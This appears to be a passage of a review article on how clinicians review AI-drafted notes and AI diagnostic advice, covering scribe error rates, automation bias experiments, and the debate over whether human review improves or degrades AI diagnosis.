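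Medical notes contain a lot of ambiguous shorthand. "CP", for example, can mean chest pain or cerebral palsy, and a model that writes it out may use the wrong term. A doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice if the draft includes a finding that nobody made. A wrong expansion is harder to notice because it is a proper medical term in a place where the reader expects one, and the doctor may have to check the original note to see that it is wrong.

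The researchers judged none of the discrepancies in the final records for physicians to be seriously consequential. That is reassuring, but zero in 58 AI-assisted documents is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 percent, and the trial took place in a single hospital.

Doctors also make errors when they write unaided, so these results should be judged against that baseline. In a study at five London hospitals, physicians checked 1,294 discharge summaries against the full patient records. Clinicians had written about half of them, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had written the rest. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 45.1 percent of the clinicians' summaries scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 26.2 percent of the AI drafts. A hospital with similar doctors could miss some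 errors in AI drafts and still send out safer summaries than before.

A Dutch academic hospital got a less favourable result. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports on 292 pairs of summaries, which clinicians rated without knowing which was AI-generated. Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5 percent of cases and the AI's in 85.3 percent. The benefit of AI drafts therefore seems to depend partly on how good a hospital's own summaries are.

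### Consultation notes from ambient scribes

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), from Ratwani's group at MedStar, tested two popular commercial ambient scribes. The team turned recordings of 11 real consultations into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident read the physician's while the scribe listened. Two residents read each script for each product, which produced 44 draft notes. The residents then searched the notes and found 127 errors in 31 of them.

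| Error | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of key information | 55 | 33 |
| Inappropriate or irrelevant addition | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong detail | 4 | 6 |
| Correct but irrelevant or misplaced text | 4 | 15 |

Omissions made up 69 percent of the errors. In one note, the physical examination section did not specify which ear the findings concerned. Biro and colleagues point out that to spot an omission, the clinician has to recall what was said, which gets harder after seeing several more patients. They expect wrong statements to be easier to recognise, but the wrong abbreviations in the emergency department suggest that clinicians can miss plausible ones too.

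The simulation ended with the draft notes, so it does not show what clinicians would have corrected before signing. A live pilot at the University of California, Davis comes closer to showing this. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts for errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports omissions in 18 percent of these drafts and invented content in 11.5 percent. Another 9.3 percent contained something said during the visit that the scribe included by accident or attributed wrongly, such as an anxiety drug that the patient's spouse was taking.

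The physicians judged most of these errors to be mild or moderate. But 19 drafts, or 5.3 percent, had an error that posed a risk of serious harm if uncorrected. One included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another incorrectly listed the patient as having diabetes. The true rates may well be higher, because the survey captured only errors the physicians noticed in notes on their own patients, typically about four hours after the visit.

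The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words and left 14.9 percent of the notes unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent of words changed. Taylor and colleagues do not report how many of the errors remained when the physicians signed the notes. The physicians had identified these errors for the survey, so they presumably corrected most of them, but the pilot can't show what happened to errors in the other 7,189 notes.

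In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians each compared 25 AI summaries with the source text and highlighted important sentences that the summaries had left out. Some reviews came with automatic warnings. In those without warnings, the clinicians found 50.4 percent of the true omissions (confidence interval 41 to 60 percent). A doctor who signs scribe notes from memory at the end of a clinic will probably find fewer, because these clinicians had the source in front of them and were told to look for omissions.

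Some errors are easy to notice because they are so odd. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care. The same clinic caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient talked about their history of cancer. A cardiologist would not normally give such advice, but this error is much easier to overlook because the line is fluent and fits the patient.

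### The time that editing takes

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reported an early live pilot of AI-drafted replies to patients at Stanford, and *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reported another at the University of California San Diego. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) examined how useful such drafts were to different members of the care team at the University of Colorado.

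*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports mixed results from live pilots. Clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports later data from NYU showing a saving of about 20 seconds per reply. Spending 20 more seconds rereading the patient's message and checking the dose would cancel that saving.

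In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) tried to estimate how much editing an AI draft needs. Their data came from 146,000 exchanges on a hospital's patient portal. Each exchange was a patient's message and the reply a clinician wrote, so the total is not a count of AI drafts that clinicians edited. The team used 144,000 of the exchanges to train models and tested the drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages.

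For each test message, a second model compared the AI draft with a clinician's reply and identified the content they had in common. This gives two measures:

precision = matching content / (matching content + content to delete)

recall = matching content / (matching content + content to add)

Three models with minimal instructions drafted replies to 300 real messages that paid expert clinicians had also answered. Measured against the experts' replies, the drafts averaged 7 percent precision and 26 percent recall. A clinician would have had to delete 93 percent of the draft's content and write about three quarters of the reply to match the expert's. The models had about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best current models would produce.

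A low score also doesn't mean a draft is wrong, since two clinicians can answer the same message differently and both be right. But sometimes the difference matters. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft said the medication might require her to adjust her diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. Seegmiller and colleagues found that models were particularly weak at asking such questions.

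Dartmouth reports that adapting the models to the way clinicians write reduced the estimated editing by 26 percent, but the team has not yet measured how long clinicians spend editing. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only once clinicians have to edit less than 30 percent of the content. He also reports that physicians save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages, which often need only a small edit.

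### What an edit rate reveals

Hospitals can collect edit rates automatically, but these rates are an unreliable measure of oversight because clinicians can edit a draft and still miss errors in it. In the emergency department trial, clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts (83 percent), yet 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviations reached the final documents.

Clinicians edit AI drafts for many reasons besides errors. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians describe rewriting drafts to match the norms of their specialty, and those whose notes face more scrutiny over billing and legal liability report more effort. Edits can also make a draft worse. In a South Korean study summarised by JUCM, an urgent care journal, six emergency physicians edited AI-drafted discharge notes. The edited notes were better than those the physicians wrote by hand, but independent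 raters scored them lower for completeness than the unedited drafts (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5).

A very low edit rate is more informative. Suppose 5.3 percent of a scribe's drafts contain a serious error, as in the pilot at Davis, and a physician signs 100 drafts in a row without changing a word. The chance that none of the 100 contained a serious error is about 0.4 percent, so the physician almost certainly missed at least one. A single unedited note is not concerning, because physicians at Davis found nothing wrong with about two thirds of the drafts they assessed.

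If physicians edit AI drafts less after six months, the drafts may have improved or the physicians may have stopped reading them closely. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking heavily edited and unedited notes as an early sign of changes in vigilance. Checking a sample of signed notes for errors could show which explanation is right, but for notes drafted by an AI scribe, reviewers would need a recording or transcript of the visit, which many clinics may not keep.

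### From simulation to practice

Physicians missed two thirds of the errors in the message simulation, but the rate in a working clinic could be higher or lower. Errors were common in the simulation, where 4 of the 18 drafts contained one. If serious errors are rarer in practice, clinicians may be less vigilant. They also read messages between appointments and at the end of long days, with no researcher watching.

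On the other hand, clinicians often know their patients. A physician who has treated a family for years might remember that a child has diabetes, or notice that a parent's message sounds unusual. Clinicians in the live pilots could also ignore the drafts, and mostly did, so many bad drafts had no chance to mislead them. The researchers also chose the errors, and two of the four concerned emergencies, which a clinic can try to keep away from the drafting tool.

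The emergency department trial avoids some of these problems because its errors arose in ordinary work. Clinicians there corrected 24 of the 44 errors in the table, or 55 percent, compared with about a third in the message simulation. But they had just seen the child and were checking a different kind of document, so the gap does not show that clinicians are more careful with real patients. Within the trial, detection ranged from 27 to 82 percent depending on the type of error. To predict how often errors will remain after review, a clinic therefore needs to know which errors its tool makes as well as how often it makes them.

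## How does wrong AI advice change professional judgement?

Wrong AI advice makes professionals less accurate, and neither training nor experience reliably prevents this. Controlled experiments with physicians and radiologists support that conclusion, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens in ordinary work.

Advice on a decision is harder to check than a draft. The clinician with the lisinopril patient could catch both errors in the drafted reply by comparing it with the prescription and the patient's message. Suppose the clinician instead asks an LLM what is causing the cough and swollen lips, and gets the answer that the patient probably has a seasonal allergy. Nothing in the record contradicts it. The clinician has to think of angioedema independently to reject it.

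### Trained physicians and planted errors

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, which were short descriptions of fictitious patients. For each vignette, they could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation, conventional diagnostic resources, or both.

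Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the rest received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, specified errors that were subtle and clinically significant but identifiable by a trained doctor. Three physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

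Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Their top-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (95 percent confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

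These averages understate the effect of one wrong recommendation, because they include three vignettes for which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the second group's top choice was correct in only about 62 percent of the vignettes with planted errors, a fall of 29 points. The fall was probably steeper among physicians who read the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the fall among those who did was about 41 points.

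The result is more telling because the physicians chose whether to look at the advice, as they would at work. When an experiment shows advice to every participant, some may follow it because they assume they are meant to. The physicians had also spent 20 hours learning that such advice can be wrong, which is probably more than most clinics would offer to comply with the AI Act's literacy duty. But the trial doesn't show that the course was useless. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that there was no untrained group, so untrained physicians might have done even worse.

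There was also no group without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of being misled with the benefit the other group got from good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below it.

The researchers planted errors in three of only six vignettes, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which errors they chose, and one very persuasive error could account for much of it. That error rate is also far higher than a clinic would accept, and, as with the planted errors in patient messages, physicians may be less vigilant when errors are rarer. The team has since tested a remedy in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, but again planted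 errors in half the cases.

### Whether experience protects

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, an older experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, examined whether senior professionals are harder to mislead. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each image and presented it as the suggestion of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

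| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even those who averaged more than 15 years in the job got most of these cases wrong. When the suggestions were right, the three experience groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital that checked its radiologists' accuracy only while the AI was working well would not learn which of them could cope with its errors.

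Later work supports the finding about beginners but is less consistent about experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a bulge that can burst. On scans with these false alarms, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Because the same readers also worked without AI, the drop among beginners shows that the wrong advice was worse for them than no advice. With 30 readings per group, though, the study can't establish that experts are immune.

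An AI can also lead experienced readers into errors of omission by failing to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service assessed 60 examinations. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The test set contained far more cancers missed by the AI than a screening clinic would see.

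Professionals can be paying attention and still follow the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was greater trust in the AI.

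### Evidence that contradicts the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, published in PLOS Digital Health in July, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments to test whether physicians who follow bad advice still learn from what happens to their patients. Physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

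The labels meant nothing. In the first experiment, 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates:

effectiveness = recovery rate with the drug − recovery rate without it

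| Experiment | AI label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (105 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 (105 physicians) | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 (118 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 (118 physicians) | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians' treatment choices made the wrong label look partly correct. At the treatment rates in the table, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled "highly sensitive" would recover, against 14 of the 30 others, only because physicians gave a drug that worked to more patients in the first group. To discover that the label was wrong, a physician had to compare recovery rates among only the treated patients in each group.

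That explanation fails for the second experiment, in which both groups recovered equally often. The average physician treated 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, so they had a fair chance to notice that the drug did nothing. Physicians still rated it at 47 out of 100 for these patients.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and nobody had told them the classification was untested. This argument is more convincing for the first few patients than for ratings given after 60 outcomes. The experiments also had no comparison group that received labels from a human expert or no labels, so they do not show that the physicians deferred because the labels came from an AI.

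### A copilot that makes its own mistakes

Studies that use planted errors do not show whether the mistakes AI systems actually make are equally misleading. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) examined a system that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses while it is under way. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. The paper's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the system.

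The physicians could see the copilot's suggestions in 140 randomly selected consultations. In the other 120, the copilot produced suggestions but did not display them. The hidden suggestions show how often physicians make the same mistake as the copilot without being influenced by it. The table gives the share of consultations in which the physician's first diagnosis matched the copilot's main suggestion.

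| Copilot's suggestion | Match when visible | Match when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

When the copilot was wrong, physicians made the same error 57 percent of the time if they saw its suggestion and 40 percent of the time if it was hidden. In the hidden cases, the case itself presumably misled them. A study without this comparison might have overstated the copilot's influence by reporting that physicians adopted 57 percent of its errors. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8 (P = 0.09), so the trial suggests overreliance on the copilot but does not establish it.

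In a small trial, showing physicians a copilot's suggestion raised their agreement with it by about 17 percentage points when it was wrong and 18 when it was right. These figures are unadjusted, but they provide no evidence that the physicians could tell good suggestions from bad ones. The physicians still did better overall with the copilot because it was right more often than wrong. After adjustment, the share of consultations in which they listed the correct diagnosis among up to three rose from 62.3 to 74.6 percent. In the easiest quarter of cases, however, their accuracy was 7.7 points lower with the copilot. That comparison was exploratory, but the result is plausible because advice can help little when physicians would have found the correct diagnosis anyway.

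### Correct advice that goes unused

Professionals also lose accuracy by disregarding correct advice. In 16 of the 89 consultations where the copilot displayed a correct suggestion, the physician listed a different diagnosis first. Some of these physicians may have listed the correct diagnosis second or third, so this is weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

Better evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment that gave professional radiologists AI predictions for some cases and not others. The predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses, partly because the radiologists departed from Bayes' rule, which specifies how far new evidence should shift a probability. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 percent chance of disease, and the AI reports a finding that is nine times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without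 it. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's own, the probability should rise to 69 percent, because the odds go from 1:4 to 9:4. Moving only to 30 percent would ignore most of the AI's information, while moving to 95 percent would rely on it too much.

Neither error shows whether people treat advice differently because it comes from a machine. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers marked as correct or incorrect and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Teachers were randomly told that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own grade. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one answer was correct, so the fair grade was 2.

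The study's main measure, the grading fairness gap, is the distance between that grade and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0. In the harsh version, the average gap was about 1.4 points when the grade supposedly came from a colleague. The AI label increased this gap by 0.30 points, or 22 percent, after adjustment (0.20 points before adjustment). The 22 percent is the increase in the average distance from the fair grade, not the share of teachers who missed the error or a drop in how often they corrected it.

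This is greater deference to AI, the opposite of algorithm aversion. In the lenient version, the AI label made no statistically significant difference (−0.11 points, confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41). That interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, although Goulas and colleagues found in a separate test that the label's effect differed between the two versions.

One study suggests that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence, but the evidence is thin because teachers were asked about the grader's competence only after they had given their grades. They also rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both versions. Deference to harsh AI grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and other teachers were uncertain.

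Most of the undercorrection also occurred without the AI label. Teachers left an average gap of 1.4 points after a colleague's harsh grade, even though they only had to count the correct answers, and the AI label increased the gap by 0.3. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Hospitals might therefore see some of the same errors if they replaced the AI with a mistaken but confident colleague.

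### From cause to frequency

Random assignment is what allows the trial by Qazi and colleagues to show that wrong advice caused the lower scores. The two groups differed only by chance and in the advice they received. But the researchers also decided how often the advice was wrong, so the trial cannot show how often AI misleads physicians at work. That depends on two quantities:

harm per case = *e* × *m*

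Here *e* is the share of cases with wrong advice, and *m* is the share of those cases in which the advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. Qazi and colleagues set *e* at 50 percent, and Dratsch and colleagues set it at 30 percent after the first ten mammograms.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with a much more accurate system. Pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI assistance, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them, so *e* was 2.3 percent. In 12 of those 120, the pathologist adopted the AI's error and became less accurate, so *m* was 10 percent and the harm was 0.2 percent of all assessments. Even if *m* had been 29 percent, the rough estimate from the ChatGPT trial, the harm would have been less than 1 percent.

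The value of *m* also depends on which cases the AI gets wrong. Researchers who plant errors can choose cases that physicians would normally solve, where wrong advice can turn many correct answers into wrong ones. The copilot's own errors were often mistakes the physicians also made unaided. Such errors add less harm, but a reviewer is also less likely to catch them.

Few observations from daily practice are available to supplement these numbers. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, most participants said that responsibility for decisions remained with the physician, and one said they would never simply adopt an AI's answer. Most had encountered invented or incorrect information, and three described a case in which an LLM had almost swayed them. Interviews like these probably undercount such cases, since a physician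 who followed wrong advice without noticing could not report it.

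## When does a human check improve on the AI alone?

A human check improves on the AI alone only if the reviewer removes more harm than they add. When the AI is often wrong, even a reviewer who misses most errors can meet that condition. As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more good outputs to spoil, so a reviewer who used to improve the results can begin to harm them.

### Errors removed and errors added

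Suppose a share *p* of the AI's outputs are wrong. The reviewer has a detection rate *d* and spoils a share *f* of the right outputs, for example by changing a dose that was correct. The errors that remain after review are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer introduced:

residual error rate = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Without review, the error rate is *p*, so review lowers it only if *pd* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. The table applies this to two clinics. In both, the reviewer catches a third of the errors, as the physicians in the MedStar message simulation did, and spoils 1 percent of the good drafts. The 1 percent figure is an assumption.

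| Per 1,000 drafts | AI wrong in 10% | AI wrong in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 100 | 10 |
| Errors corrected | 33 | 3 |
| Good drafts spoiled | 9 | 10 |
| Wrong after review | 76 | 17 |

Review lowers the error rate from 10 to 7.6 percent in the first clinic and raises it from 1 to 1.7 percent in the second, although the reviewers are equally careful. With these values of *d* and *f*, review breaks even at an AI error rate of about 2.9 percent.

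Counting errors ignores how much harm each one does. In the second clinic, the reviewer adds about three errors for each one removed. If the removed error is a missing warning about swollen lips and the added ones are confusing sentences, patients are still better off with the review. Review reduces total harm if the errors it removes are on average more than about three times as harmful as those it adds. But reviewers do not necessarily catch the worst errors. In the MedStar simulation, physicians missed the diabetic ketoacidosis at least as often as a misspelled drug name.

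The detection rate may also fall as errors become rarer, because people check a usually reliable aid less closely. If *d* fell to 10 percent in the second clinic, the residual error rate would be 1.9 percent, and the break-even point would rise to about 9 percent. A less attentive reviewer may also change fewer good drafts. If a reviewer approves everything, *d* and *f* are both zero, so the review takes time without changing the error rate.

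### People, AI and the two together

BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) describes a "fundamental theorem of informatics", which holds that a human and a computer together outperform either alone. Experiments support only half of this claim. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer does.

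The table gives results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A positive value means the combination did better.

| People and AI together, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone, where people beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
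| AI alone, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with an AI than alone. Adding a person to an AI improved results when the person was better than the AI and made them worse when the AI was better.

In two tasks from one of the pooled papers, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, but adding a person improved accuracy in only one. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, 4 points below the AI alone. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, 17 points above the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

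The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone (*g* = +0.19), but the confidence interval includes zero (−0.09 to 0.48). A clinician's editing of a draft reply is closer to creating than to choosing, so the meta-analysis gives less reason to expect a loss there than in diagnosis. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and the meta-analysis provides little evidence about current models because its search ended only seven months after LLMs became widely available to the public.

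The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical study had one session, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. In the few studies with feedback, humans and AI together tended to do slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (*g* = 0.12). In studies without feedback, they tended to do slightly worse (*g* = −0.17). Neither estimate differs clearly from zero, and no study randomly assigned who received feedback. Feedback is also not always enough. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw every patient's outcome and still believed meaningless AI labels.

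In medicine, a trial from late 2023 first drew wide attention to the possibility that physicians using an AI might do worse than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

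Some physicians may have received weaker answers from GPT-4 than those that scored 92 percent, so the result doesn't show that they made good answers worse. The researchers had refined the prompt for the GPT-4-only runs, while the physicians wrote their own, and 29 of the 50 used LLMs less than once a month or never. The GPT-4-only score also comes from three runs on the same six cases, and its adjusted lead of 16 points over physicians without GPT-4 has a confidence interval from 2 to 30. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the trial is mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do.

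### Microsoft's diagnostic system

A more recent comparison involves the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which Microsoft AI presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) alongside a paper in Science on 22 October. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the software as coordinating a simulated panel of experts. It first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. It then orders tests, considers the results and orders more if necessary, revising its hypotheses as it goes.

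*"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a test of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's medical diagnosis tool, on 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83 percent of the cases. Physicians found it in 22 percent without reference materials and in 36 percent with textbooks and web searches. On a separate set of US emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

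The physicians' working conditions account for part of the gap. Reference materials alone raised their score by 14 points. The physicians were also general practitioners and general internists, whereas hospitals would normally pass such cases to specialists or a team. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, notes that the comparison included no specialists and that much of the system's gain came from better underlying models rather than from Microsoft's coordinating software. In an earlier comparison, from 2025, 21 generalists working without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI diagnosed 19.9 percent of cases, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

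These figures compare the system with physicians who worked without it. They put the system's error rate, *p*, at 17 percent on the journal cases, but they do not include *d*, the share of its errors that reviewers catch, or *f*, the share of its correct diagnoses that reviewers spoil. If reviewers caught a third of the errors, review would help unless they also spoiled more than about 7 percent of the correct diagnoses. A generalist who solves 36 percent of such cases alone could easily spoil more than that by overruling the system whenever they disagreed with it.

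### The case for removing the reviewer

In an August 2026 JAMA essay, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, keeping humans in or on the loop to correct it is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" (reported in Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, and perhaps many, clinical workflows by 2030.

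They argue first that LLMs already match or outperform physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing several chronic diseases. In one study they cite, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of 302. Second, they cite the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues to show that when an AI outperforms people, adding human judgment makes the results worse. They attribute this partly to algorithm aversion, which raises *f* because physicians overrule correct advice. They also attribute it to deskilling, the loss of professional ability through reliance on automation, which would lower *d*.

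The first step is well supported for the tasks in the tests, but the second does not follow from it. A physician can be much worse than MAI-DxO overall and still improve its results. Suppose the physician changes only five of 100 diagnoses, the ones they have strong reason to doubt. If they fix three of the 17 wrong diagnoses and spoil two of the 83 right ones, accuracy rises from 83 to 84 percent. This requires reviewers to choose well which diagnoses to change. On average, the people in the pooled experiments did not choose that well, and the Madrid copilot trial found no sign that physicians could tell the copilot's good suggestions from its bad ones. But the essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians with AI did not outperform AI alone, which is compatible with a check that neither improves nor worsens the results.

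The four essayists acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated examinations. They also note that AI still behaves unpredictably in some adversarial tests and that current robots cannot perform surgery or deliver babies. They acknowledge that a few recent studies found that physicians did as well as AI or better, including on cases with atypical features. Two of the essayists have commercial interests in AI. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai, OpenAI and other AI ventures.

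The American Medical Association rejects the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" and that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He may be right about the physician's role, but this doesn't show that a physician's review makes an AI's diagnosis more accurate.

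### What simulated cases leave out

A better objection is that the AI may not receive the facts it needs. The physician Robert Wachter accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when it is given a curated set of facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. But patients often do not know which facts matter. Wachter points to an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received a written vignette.

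In a reply that Wachter (2026) published as *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople in the Oxford study were relaying someone else's symptoms. One described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache". They argue that a real patient would have said how bad it was. They also cite a study of 461 real online visits in which an AI questioned the patients and made recommendations. Physicians saw the same patients and had access to the AI's recommendations, but the physicians' recommendations were rated lower than the AI's.

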